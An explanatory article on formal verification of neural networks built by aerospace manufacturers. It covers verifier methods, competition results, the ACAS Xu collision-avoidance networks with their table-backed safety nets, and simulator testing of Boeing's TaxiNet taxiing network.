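# Formal verification of neural networks built by aerospace manufacturers: what the case studies show

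## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network uses a program called a verifier to prove mathematically that the network meets a stated property for every input in a defined set, or to find an input that violates it. Engineers used such proofs on conventional safety-critical software long before researchers adapted them to neural networks. Since about 2020, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Airbus and Thales have run verifiers on their own networks for steering an aircraft along a taxiway, detecting obstacles, warning of collisions, estimating how long a bearing will last, predicting the stress in a structure and flagging faults in a satellite.

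The case for proof starts from the fact that tests cover only a finite list of inputs. A network that gets all of them right can still fail on an input that lies between two of them. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can flip the output. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, a study of two Boeing networks by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, gives this as one reason why industry has been slow to use neural networks where safety is at stake.

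### The verification problem

A feed-forward network is a function f that passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer takes the vector x from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned vector b, which gives z = Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to each component of z. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

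The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the network is a fixed formula. The formula may be enormous, but a proof is possible because anyone with the file can read every coefficient.

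A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The verification problem is then a single question:

for every x in X, is f(x) in Y?

Where the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can often write X and Y down directly. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, picks the advisory with the lowest score. One of its properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay under a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Images are harder. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, a paper on a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, point out that nobody knows how to define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. (If somebody could, there would be little need for the network.)

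Most work on images tries to prove only local robustness. For an input x₀, such as a photograph, and a perturbation radius ε, let X be the set of inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each component, and let Y be the set of outputs that give the same class as x₀. The property holds if every input in X produces an output in Y, so that no permitted change to the photograph changes its class. For a network that outputs a number instead of a class, the equivalent property is local stability, which means that small input changes move the output by no more than a stated amount.

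A classifier is locally robust around an image if small changes to the image don't change the label it assigns, even if that label is wrong. A classifier that labelled every picture "vehicle" would be perfectly robust, so Kouvaros and colleagues started only from images that the network had classified correctly.

A query to a verifier ends in a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout. Some tools stop before the time limit and report "unknown", which, like a timeout, leaves open whether the property is true. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but trusting a proof requires trusting the program that produced it.

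### One small network, three methods

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. (The formula is the absolute value of x in disguise, so the true maximum is 1, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.)

Interval arithmetic pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network, one operation at a time. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. ReLU never decreases, so it turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. Adding the two resulting intervals gives [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to settle whether y can exceed 1.5. It is loose because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, though the first needs x = 1 and the second needs x = −1. Lemesle and colleagues give a starker example of the same problem, in which interval arithmetic evaluates x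 − x as [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1].

Linear relaxation keeps x in the formula. Over an interval from l to u that straddles zero, ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the end points of its graph. With l = −1 and u = 1 that line is (z + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. CROWN, the technique at the core of the strongest current verifier, carries such linear bounds through a whole network. PyRAT's zonotopes get a similar effect by writing each neuron as a weighted sum of shared symbols, so that dependencies between neurons can cancel. All of these are forms of bound propagation.

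Splitting considers each case separately and calculates the output exactly. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The relaxation cannot settle the tighter claim y ≤ 0.8. Its upper bound is still 1, which exceeds 0.8, but y may never reach that bound. Splitting into cases produces a counterexample. In the first case y = x, so x = 1 gives y = 1.

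The relaxation generally performs worse than it does in this example. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) on the same interval, the true maximum is 0, but the best bound that straight lines can give is 0.5. The relaxation would therefore fail to prove the true claim that the value is at most 0.25. Splitting on the sign of x proves it immediately.

### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are incomplete methods on their own. Anything they prove is true, but they may end without an answer. Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample. It does this by some form of splitting the problem into smaller cases.

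One family of complete methods uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding whether any values satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for a violation, which in the example is an x in [−1, 1] with y > 1.5. Each neuron adds the condition that either its input is positive and its output equals its input, or its input is not positive and its output is zero. If no x satisfies all the conditions, the property holds. The first neural network verifiers used this method on small networks.

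The other family uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable δ, either 0 or 1, records whether a neuron is off or on. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output a, four inequalities do the job:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, so the encoding is exact. Kouvaros and colleagues describe this "big-M" encoding for Venus, the verifier they used on Boeing's networks. Venus passes the resulting problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The property holds if and only if the problem has no solution.

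For the first neuron of the example, the last two inequalities read a ≤ δ and a ≤ x + 1 − δ. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, adding them gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is the same straight line as in the linear relaxation. Branch and bound first solves this easier version with fractional δ. If the bound is good enough, it stops. Otherwise it fixes one neuron to "on" and then to "off", solves both halves, and keeps splitting any that are still unresolved.

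The time this takes depends mostly on how many neurons are undecided, meaning that their input could be positive or negative over X. A neuron whose input is certain to keep the same sign over all of X needs no split, while n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. A larger perturbation radius widens every neuron's range and leaves more neurons undecided, so verifying the same network on the same photograph can be easy at one radius and infeasible at ten times that radius.

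A clever encoding is unlikely to remove this worst case, because the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The search is in the class NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check. It is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". No known method solves every instance of 3-SAT without the time growing explosively. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron, ReLU(r − p − q), outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of one such neuron per clause is 0 exactly when every clause holds, and a few more neurons exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

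The worst case is a poor guide to the typical case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this construction to build 100 test queries, with up to 100 variables each, for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the field's annual comparison of tools. Three tools solved all of them, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

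### How to read a perturbation radius

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value of a pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most networks receive these numbers scaled to the range 0 to 1, where one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A radius of 0.01 therefore allows every value to change by up to about two and a half levels. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so a proof at that radius covers no 8-bit image except the original.

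Academic benchmarks often state the radius as a fraction for this reason, and 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 are common in the competition. Its traffic-sign benchmark instead lists radii from 1 to 15, presumably in raw grey levels, since a radius of 1 on the scaled range would admit every possible image. Readers therefore need to know how the pixels are scaled to interpret ε.

A reader also cannot tell from the radius alone which real disturbances fall inside the region. Each pixel value may change independently by up to ε, so the region contains every pattern of faint noise, including a slight brightening of the whole image. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the new image of the same scene generally falls outside the region, because the values along any sharp edge change by far more than ε.

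### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has run every year since 2020. The tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025 the organisers scored 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended one. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of these queries, or 94%. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both years.

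| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace, bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, larger image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

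The tools have improved greatly since the original ACAS Xu verification runs, which took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query. The rise on CIFAR-100 probably also reflects real progress, though results from different years are not strictly comparable. The Collins benchmark, for instance, produced 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples in 2025 but 45 and 17 in 2026, presumably because a script generates its properties around randomly chosen points.

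The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries on indoor-vision networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements in those queries were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. It settled only 38 of 60 queries in a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who assembled the benchmark, deliberately included queries that α,β-CROWN could not finish in 1,000 seconds. Over the complete test sets of the same six networks, it reached that limit on 2,994 of 60,000 queries.

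Provable robustness also reduces those networks' accuracy. One of them classifies 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify only 35% at a radius of 8/255. A related network classifies 84% correctly, with 66% certified at a radius of 2/255.

Splitting helped tools prove more properties in these results. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while the complete tools at the top of the table proved all of them.

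Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 such answers, and the winner returned one. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same queries, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs must have been false. This may be because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

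Rounding is a subtler problem. The mathematics assumes real numbers, but computers round them, and this can determine whether a result very close to the limit satisfies the property. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. PyRAT can guard against this by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but only on an ordinary processor, and users can turn this off for speed.

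### From benchmark to industrial case

A manufacturer's network differs from a benchmark most obviously in size. Verifier developers mostly test on MNIST, with images of 28 × 28 grey pixels, or CIFAR-10, with 32 × 32 colour pixels. Boeing's obstacle classifier has about 100,000 neurons and takes images of 255 × 255 colour pixels, or 195,075 input values. Venus could not write out the MILP problem for it within the available memory and time. Kouvaros and colleagues had to rewrite the encoding to exploit the fact that each convolutional neuron reads only a small patch. A second Collins Aerospace benchmark in the competition has 1.2 million inputs. In 2026 it consisted of six queries with a total of six hours to solve them, and it was in the extended track because fewer than half of the participants had voted to include it in the main one.

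Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of queries. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out every image on which plain CROWN succeeds, so the 80% score understates how well a verifier would do on a random sample of images for the same network. Scores can also overstate what an engineer would get on a new network, because the teams may tune their tools for each benchmark.

The larger difference, I would argue on the industry's behalf, is who writes the property.

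In a competition, X and Y are already defined, but a manufacturer has to decide which inputs represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, called its operational design domain, and which outputs count as safe. When the network steers the aircraft, its outputs also change its next inputs, so proving a property of a single decision may reveal little about where the aircraft ends up. Collins Aerospace offered its bearing-life benchmark mainly to strengthen the exchange between verification researchers and the aerospace industry. Certification was part of the background, because safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods for authorities to approve them. Proofs could become part of learning assurance, the European regulator's term for evidence that a learned component was developed and trained to meet its requirements.

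Nearly all the networks that the manufacturers have run through a verifier were prototypes, not products in use on aircraft. For Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Boeing built the two networks that Kouvaros and colleagues studied. Collins Aerospace presented its bearing-life networks as a realistic use case for future avionics.

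## Networks that replace the collision-avoidance tables, 2017 to 2026

The manufacturers took their tools, and some of their ideas about what to prove, from earlier work on ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes, but engineers from Airbus and Collins Aerospace later helped design a controller around similar networks.

### From a table to 45 networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to develop the ACAS X family of systems to replace TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories about once a second: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (a turn of 3 degrees per second).

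The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system), the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers computed good advisories in advance, using a model of how encounters unfold under uncertainty, and stored the results in a lookup table. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid of 120 million points with a score for each of the five advisories at every point. These 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

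The designers had already thinned the table to this size from hundreds of gigabytes, but it is still too big for most avionics. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

The proposed replacement was a set of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Each network has 13,305 weights, so all 45 take up about 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

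Replacing the tables with networks created a new testing problem. A network produces answers for every point between a table's finite set of entries, as well as for the entries themselves. The 1.5 million simulated encounters developers had previously used to test the system could not cover all those points.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

At Stanford, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier that could handle networks of this size. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex belongs to the SMT family and extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a list of linear conditions. A ReLU is not a linear condition, so Reluplex gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent. It first satisfies the linear conditions,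 then picks a neuron whose output is wrong for its input, corrects it, and repairs any linear conditions that the correction broke. Reluplex splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after the neuron has needed five corrections. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex did much better than general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries with a four-hour limit. It answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The optimiser Gurobi answered three, and the SMT solver Z3 answered none.

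The ten properties each describe a kind of encounter and restrict the advice that a network may give in it.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
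| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | all proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

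Altogether the answered queries took about ten days of computing.

Katz and colleagues responded to the counterexamples in two ways. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex also found violations of property 2 in 35 of 36 networks, which had a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away. Katz and colleagues reported this behaviour as acceptable, so the fault was in the property, which was too strict.

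*Reluplex* (2017) tested local robustness, meaning whether small input changes can alter the advisory, at five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. At another, a change of 0.05 could flip the advisory but a change of 0.025 could not. Such flips are not necessarily dangerous. *DeepSafe* (2017) used the Reluplex solver to look for similar cases in one of the networks, and ACAS Xu specialists dismissed the results as border cases of little interest.

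Rounding error affects all these proofs. Reluplex measured the accumulated error and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that this guarantees a correct answer.

These prototypes probably became the standard test for several reasons. They have only five inputs, all physical quantities, so a reader can understand what a property means without knowing anything about networks. Katz and colleagues put their code and experiments online. At the time, the queries were also hard enough to defeat general solvers but easy enough to finish in days.

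### A controller that falls back on the table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) objected in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that ten properties covering ten kinds of encounter would not be enough for certification, and that these properties had no explicit link to the standard for collision avoidance. The paper's ten authors included Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus, Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace and Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre.

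Their alternative was to treat the table itself as the specification. The authorities had already recognised the standardised tables, so if a network is shown to give the same advice as the table, no separate argument is needed about what good advice is.

The construction first divides the input space into boxes along the table's own grid lines. Each box spans two neighbouring values each of distance, direction and heading, so its eight corners are entries in the table. Damour and colleagues considered aircraft at the same height (τ = 0) and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which gave 304,000 boxes. They argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, because the advice is similar when the aircraft fly more slowly.

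For each box they listed the advisories at the corners. If all eight corners give "clear of conflict", the network must output "clear of conflict" everywhere in the box. If six corners give "clear of conflict" and two give "weak left", the frontier between the two advisories runs through the box, and the network may output either. For a box l the property is

decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l)

where NN is the network and LUT the lookup table. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so the network has no freedom at all.

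A verifier then has to rule out every other advisory. It can rule out "strong right", for example, by finding a permitted advisory that scores lower than "strong right" throughout the box. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, an incomplete method that carries linear bounds through the network much as CROWN does. It processed all the boxes in about 15 minutes. They then ran two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. These solvers needed 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

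The boxes without a proof form the safety net, a small extract of the original table. In flight, a check module determines whether the current situation lies in one of these boxes. If so, the controller takes the advisory from the extract. Otherwise, the controller runs the network.

Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a talk on her group's certification research, reports that between 84% and 94% of the 304,000 boxes passed, depending on the networks. These shares make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because at distances above 10,000 feet the table gives "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, which is easy to learn and prove. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of the entries are "clear of conflict", the networks agree with the table less often, and DeepPoly's results tend to be inconclusive. The fallback is therefore likely to be used most often when the intruder is close.

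The fallback needs very little memory at fixed speeds. Each box takes 24 bytes, for two corners with three coordinates each, so even the 49,330 boxes that failed with the least successful networks take only about 1.2 MB. The size of the networks themselves is less clear. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB of network parameters for the 2021 design, which has layers of 50 neurons, but this is hard to reconcile with the 3 MB that the 45 original networks occupy. Either figure is much smaller than the 4 GB table an aircraft would otherwise have to carry.

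### Proofs over the whole input space

The obvious gap in this argument was that it assumed fixed speeds. By 2023 the group had let both speeds vary, which increased the number of boxes from 304,000 to about 36.8 million, each with five dimensions. Pagetti compared four sets of networks.

| Networks | Fixed speeds: time | Fixed speeds: boxes proved | All speeds: time | All speeds: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
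| The original networks from the Reluplex study | 5 days | 84% | over a year | |
| "Adversarial" | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| "Corner" | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | |
| "Deellip" | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The labels in quotation marks are Pagetti's. "Adversarial" presumably means that the engineers trained the networks on deliberately disturbed inputs, and "deellip" seems to refer to deel-lip, a software library for networks whose outputs cannot change steeply. If so, the training method greatly affects how long it takes to prove anything about a network. Over the full range of speeds, verifying the "deellip" networks took a tenth of the time needed for the "adversarial" ones, and the share of boxes that passed was only half a percentage point lower.

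Covering all speeds also increases the memory needed. With the "adversarial" networks, about 2.4 million boxes remained without a proof. Each five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes in the same format, so the safety net would grow to nearly 100 MB. That is still a small fraction of 4 GB, but far larger than the original 45 networks, and the safety net would cover only aircraft at the same height.

Besides agreement with a table, an engineer might want to prove that a network is stable everywhere. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of stability in 2017, which requires that for any two inputs that differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε. The verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of neurons, over the entire input space. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

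The definition of stability has to concern scores, because advisories cannot be stable everywhere. The system must at some point switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn, and at that boundary an arbitrarily small change in the input changes the advisory. The box method handles this by permitting the advisories on both sides for any box that lies on the boundary.

MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* is a worked example that shows customers of the company's verification library how to check that the 45 networks reproduce the table's predictions. It indicates that engineers can now buy tools for this kind of check, though a vendor's tutorial is weak evidence of how well the tools work.

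### What happens after the first turn

Checking a network against the table tests one advisory at a time. The main question is whether the two aircraft can ever have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Answering it requires analyzing the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the movement of both aircraft.

Collins Aerospace was involved early. Clavière (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, set out the loop for the five networks with τ = 0, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applied the idea to ACAS Xu. The analysis combined an interval-based verifier for the networks with a simulation that guarantees limits on the aircraft's positions. Barrett, Kochenderfer and colleagues also worked with two GE researchers on networks for the small-drone version of ACAS Xu.

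Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, whose team included the US Air Force Research Laboratory, turned the problem into ten test encounters in which the aircraft start on a collision course. Their exact starting positions are uncertain, for example by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The verifier follows the whole set of possible positions at once. It moves the set forward by two seconds of flight, converts it into inputs for the network, and calculates which advisories the network could issue. If the set straddles a boundary between advisories, more than one is possible, and the verifier has to follow each separately. Each advisory also determines which of the five networks is used next.

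Loose bounds are a problem here because any excess in one step carries into the next. In the seven encounters where the intruder comes from the side, the interval method from 2020 could prove only 75% of the starting area safe, and it took 10 to 100 times as long as in the other encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets, which describe a region by a centre, some directions and linear conditions on how far to go in each direction. Two tools based on star sets, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten encounters safe over the full starting area.

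These proofs use a simplified model. Both aircraft keep a constant speed and altitude, the networks receive exact positions instead of sensor estimates, and a new advisory arrives every two seconds, though the real system issues one every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also state that the ten encounters are only a sample of the possible ones.

By contrast, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), from Stony Brook University, found that the system it analyzed was unsafe. It used backward reachability, which starts from collisions. The method works out which situations could have led to a collision one step earlier, keeps only those in which the network would have issued the advisory concerned, and repeats the step. If no situations remain, the system is safe. If the chain reaches back to an ordinary starting position, the result is a complete encounter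 that ends in a collision. To keep the number of situations finite, the analysis rounds them to a grid before passing them to the network.

The result is consistent with the ten proofs, which cover only ten starting regions. It also shows how little the 2017 properties could establish, since the networks had passed most of them and could still steer an aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues had seen this gap and suggested, as a next step, checking that the networks' advice avoids collisions.

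It is harder to judge how far the objection applies to the hybrid controller. The Stony Brook analysis concerned the prototype networks with no table behind them. A hybrid follows the table wherever the table gives a clear answer, so it should be roughly as safe as the table. But in a frontier box it may pick a different permitted advisory than the table would, and a series of such choices could lead the aircraft along a different path. Damour and colleagues intended to add simulation and reachability analysis partly for this reason. No controller can prevent every collision, because no advisory will help if two aircraft meet head-on and are already too close to turn.

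Reachability tools usually check an encounter only over a fixed length of time. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer proposed a method that reuses results from control theory to obtain guarantees for unlimited time.

### Safety nets in 2026

In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), revisited combining a network with a table. Nobody had published enough detail to reproduce the 2021 design, so they released their own code and data. They used HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes.

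Their version uses exhaustive testing instead of a verifier, which counts as a proof because the list of inputs is finite. They ran every network on every point of the table's grid, compared its answers with the table's, and stored each point where the network was wrong. In use, the controller rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point before it consults the stored exceptions or the network, so the network never receives an untested input.

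| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Points the networks get right | Size of the networks | Size of the stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS X table. This comparison is generous, because a much smaller table would do the same job. The controller rounds to the grid and uses only the best advisory, so a plain list could store one byte per grid point. For HCAS, which has about 2.15 million points, the list would take about 2.2 MB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS it would take about 36 MB, compared with more than 220 MB. Christensen and colleagues propose, but did not build, a tighter storage format that could reduce VCAS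 to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. HCAS would still be larger than its list, because its networks alone take more than 2.2 MB.

Any real saving would have to come from the full-sized system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states, and they warn that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast.

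HCAS has 41 grid values for a full circle of directions, so neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart if the spacing is even. Rounding to this grid can therefore remove a difference of several degrees between two intruders, whereas the original tables interpolate between entries. The boxes of 2021 gave a guarantee for the regions between grid points, but solving them took days. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their work to these regions for future research.

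## Boeing's runway centreline tracker, 2020 to 2023

Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline, takes a photograph as input. Engineers can compare the advice of an ACAS Xu network, which takes five physical quantities as inputs, with a table. No such table exists for every possible photograph of a runway, and the set of all such photographs is hard to define. Every analysis of TaxiNet between 2020 and 2023 had to work around these problems.

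### The network and its controller

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance in metres from the aircraft to the centreline) and the heading error (the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A conventional, hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft then moves and the camera takes the next image. Airbus's 2024 taxiing network classifies the objects in the image instead of estimating these errors.

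Boeing built TaxiNet for the Assured Autonomy programme. One version has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 input values. Three of its layers use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged, as ReLU does, but turns a negative z into eᶻ − 1. Linear inequalities like those Venus uses for ReLU cannot encode this curve exactly.

On 11,108 test images, that version's estimates were wrong by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so the average error would be most of the allowed deviation. A controller can partly smooth out errors that change direction from one image to the next, but it cannot correct an error that persists.

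### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions, runs a simulation for each and measures how close the system comes to breaking its specification. The team included researchers from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers an early version of the network but did not tell them which images it was trained on, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in the training images might be.

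The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language for defining probability distributions over scenes. Their program chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and, in a third of cases, an amount of rain. It placed the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. For each scene, the X-Plane flight simulator generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds.

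Many runs started more than 1.5 metres from the centreline, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed Boeing's requirement. The aircraft now had to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. They chose starting positions from which this was always possible.

VerifAI gives each run a score ρ as well as a pass or fail. For Boeing's original requirement the score is

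ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline during the run, in metres)

A negative score means the aircraft broke the requirement, and its size shows by how much. (The literature calls this score "robustness", but it is unrelated to local robustness.) A search algorithm can use the score to move towards worse conditions. Such a search was hardly necessary in the first experiment, because only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs met the relaxed requirement, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

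Fremont and colleagues then plotted the scores against each condition to find out why. TaxiNet consistently failed in dim early-morning light. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where the aircraft veered completely off it. The airport map showed that another runway crossed at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images confirmed that the centreline and edge markings were obscured there.

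Poor results on clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the images were bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was to blame, they ran cloudless scenes that varied only the time of day, with X-Plane's shadow rendering on and then off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. Tyre marks on the runway, which they had also suspected, made almost no difference.

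A local robustness proof would probably have missed all of these problems. A shadow changes a whole patch of pixels by much more than the few grey levels a typical perturbation radius allows.

The fault could still have been in the controller, so Fremont and colleagues reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed, which means the network's errors had caused the failures.

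### What retraining fixed

The researchers used the same Scenic program to generate new training images, keeping the training set the same size as before.

| Network | Source of training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
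| Specialised | More scenes near the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the intersection remained difficult. With the specialised network, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, that network did worse than the other two retrained networks.

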